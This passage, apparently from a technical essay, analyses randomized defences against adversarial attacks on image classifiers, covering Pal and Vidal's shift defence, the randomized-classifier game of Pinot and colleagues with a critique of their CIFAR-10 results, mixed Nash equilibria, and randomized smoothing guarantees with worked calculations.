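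A one-dimensional example shows how much a fixed shift can differ from ordinary noise. Suppose half the images belong to one class and lie 0.5ε to the right of the boundary, and the other half belong to the other class and lie 0.5ε to the left. The attack moves every image by ε, to the wrong side. If the defender then shifts everything to the right by 0.75ε, the images that started on the right are classified correctly again, and accuracy is 50%. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε restores each image with a probability of only 25%. In 3,072 dimensions, noise from the whole ball moves an image towards the boundary by only about 2% of ε, so it would restore practically none of them, while the fixed shift would still restore half.

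Pal and Vidal tested their defence on pairs of classes from MNIST, using a shift computed from training images. Average accuracy under the full push towards the boundary rose from 53.3% to 71.2%. They measured this on a flattened version of the network that satisfies their assumptions, not on the real network. The flat boundary is a particular problem for the fragility results because the return rates are above one half.

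Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, make a stronger case for randomness. They model the problem as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker receives a small penalty, either for moving images at all or for moving them far. They prove that no pair of deterministic choices is stable, because once the defender adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes better. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier, a random mixture does better in the worst case. The mixture usually uses the original classifier and sometimes uses a second one that is the best response to attacks on the first.

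In one example, eight attacks succeed against a simple classifier. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which blocks five of them but allows four new ones, leaving seven. If the defender chooses between the two classifiers at random with equal odds, two of the old attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

The experiments are less convincing than the proof. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, which they trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. They report 55% accuracy for the mixture under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. But an attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the one they list for comparison, the mixture's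 accuracy would then be at most

$$0.8\times 0.42+0.2\times 1=0.536$$

even if the second network never made a mistake. For their strongest ℓ2 attack, the same calculation gives at most 48%, whereas they report 53%. The adaptive attacks were therefore probably weaker than a simple static one. If an attacker could fool both networks with the same images, accuracy could fall to 34%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

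This doesn't affect the theorem, but the theorem is limited to attackers who don't randomise and to mixtures of different classifiers. Pinot and colleagues say that their analysis isn't based on noise, though they note that a network with noisy inputs amounts to an infinite mixture of slightly shifted networks. The proof doesn't show that this particular mixture performs better than the original network.

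They left open whether the game has a stable solution when both sides can randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that it always has approximate ones. The game has no duality gap, meaning that the best result the defender can guarantee equals the result the attacker can hold them to. The paper also gives algorithms for training a mixture of classifiers that comes close to this value. A good random defence may therefore need several classifiers trained for the purpose, which takes much more work than adding noise to an existing one.

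### Noise that comes with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. The defender classifies many copies of the image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the most common label. Lécuyer and co-authors derived a guarantee for this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter were among those who sharpened it in 2019. (Pal and Vidal also call their defence "randomized smoothing", but it doesn't use Gaussian noise.)

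Suppose the noisy copies of a clean image get the true label with probability p, where p is above one half. Then no change with an ℓ2 length of less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at distance R. If the attacker moves the image straight towards it by a distance r, the probability of the true label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R. For any other shape of region with the same p, the probability falls by no more than this.

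The uniform noise of Wu and colleagues has a standard deviation of about 0.018. Gaussian noise of that size gives a very small radius even if the network labels 99.9% of noisy copies correctly:

$$R=0.018\times 3.09\approx 0.056$$

A change of length 0.056, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by only a quarter of a brightness level. The usual attack budget allows a change of up to 1.74, which is 31 times as long. Covering that whole budget at the same p would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.56, more than half the brightness range.

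Uniform noise allows a different guarantee, based on how much the possible noisy versions of the original image overlap with those of the attacked image. With a radius of eight levels and p = 0.999, the guarantee covers only changes that add up to about 8 to 11 levels over all 3,072 pixel values, depending on how the attacker spreads them, while the attack budget allows 24,576.

The guarantee also requires many runs of the network. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.999, a defender would need about 6,900 noisy copies in a row to get the same label, whereas the noise defence of Wu and colleagues uses a single draw. The guarantee depends on noisy copies of the clean image, so the guaranteed radius around the original can be tiny even when an attacked image is very fragile.
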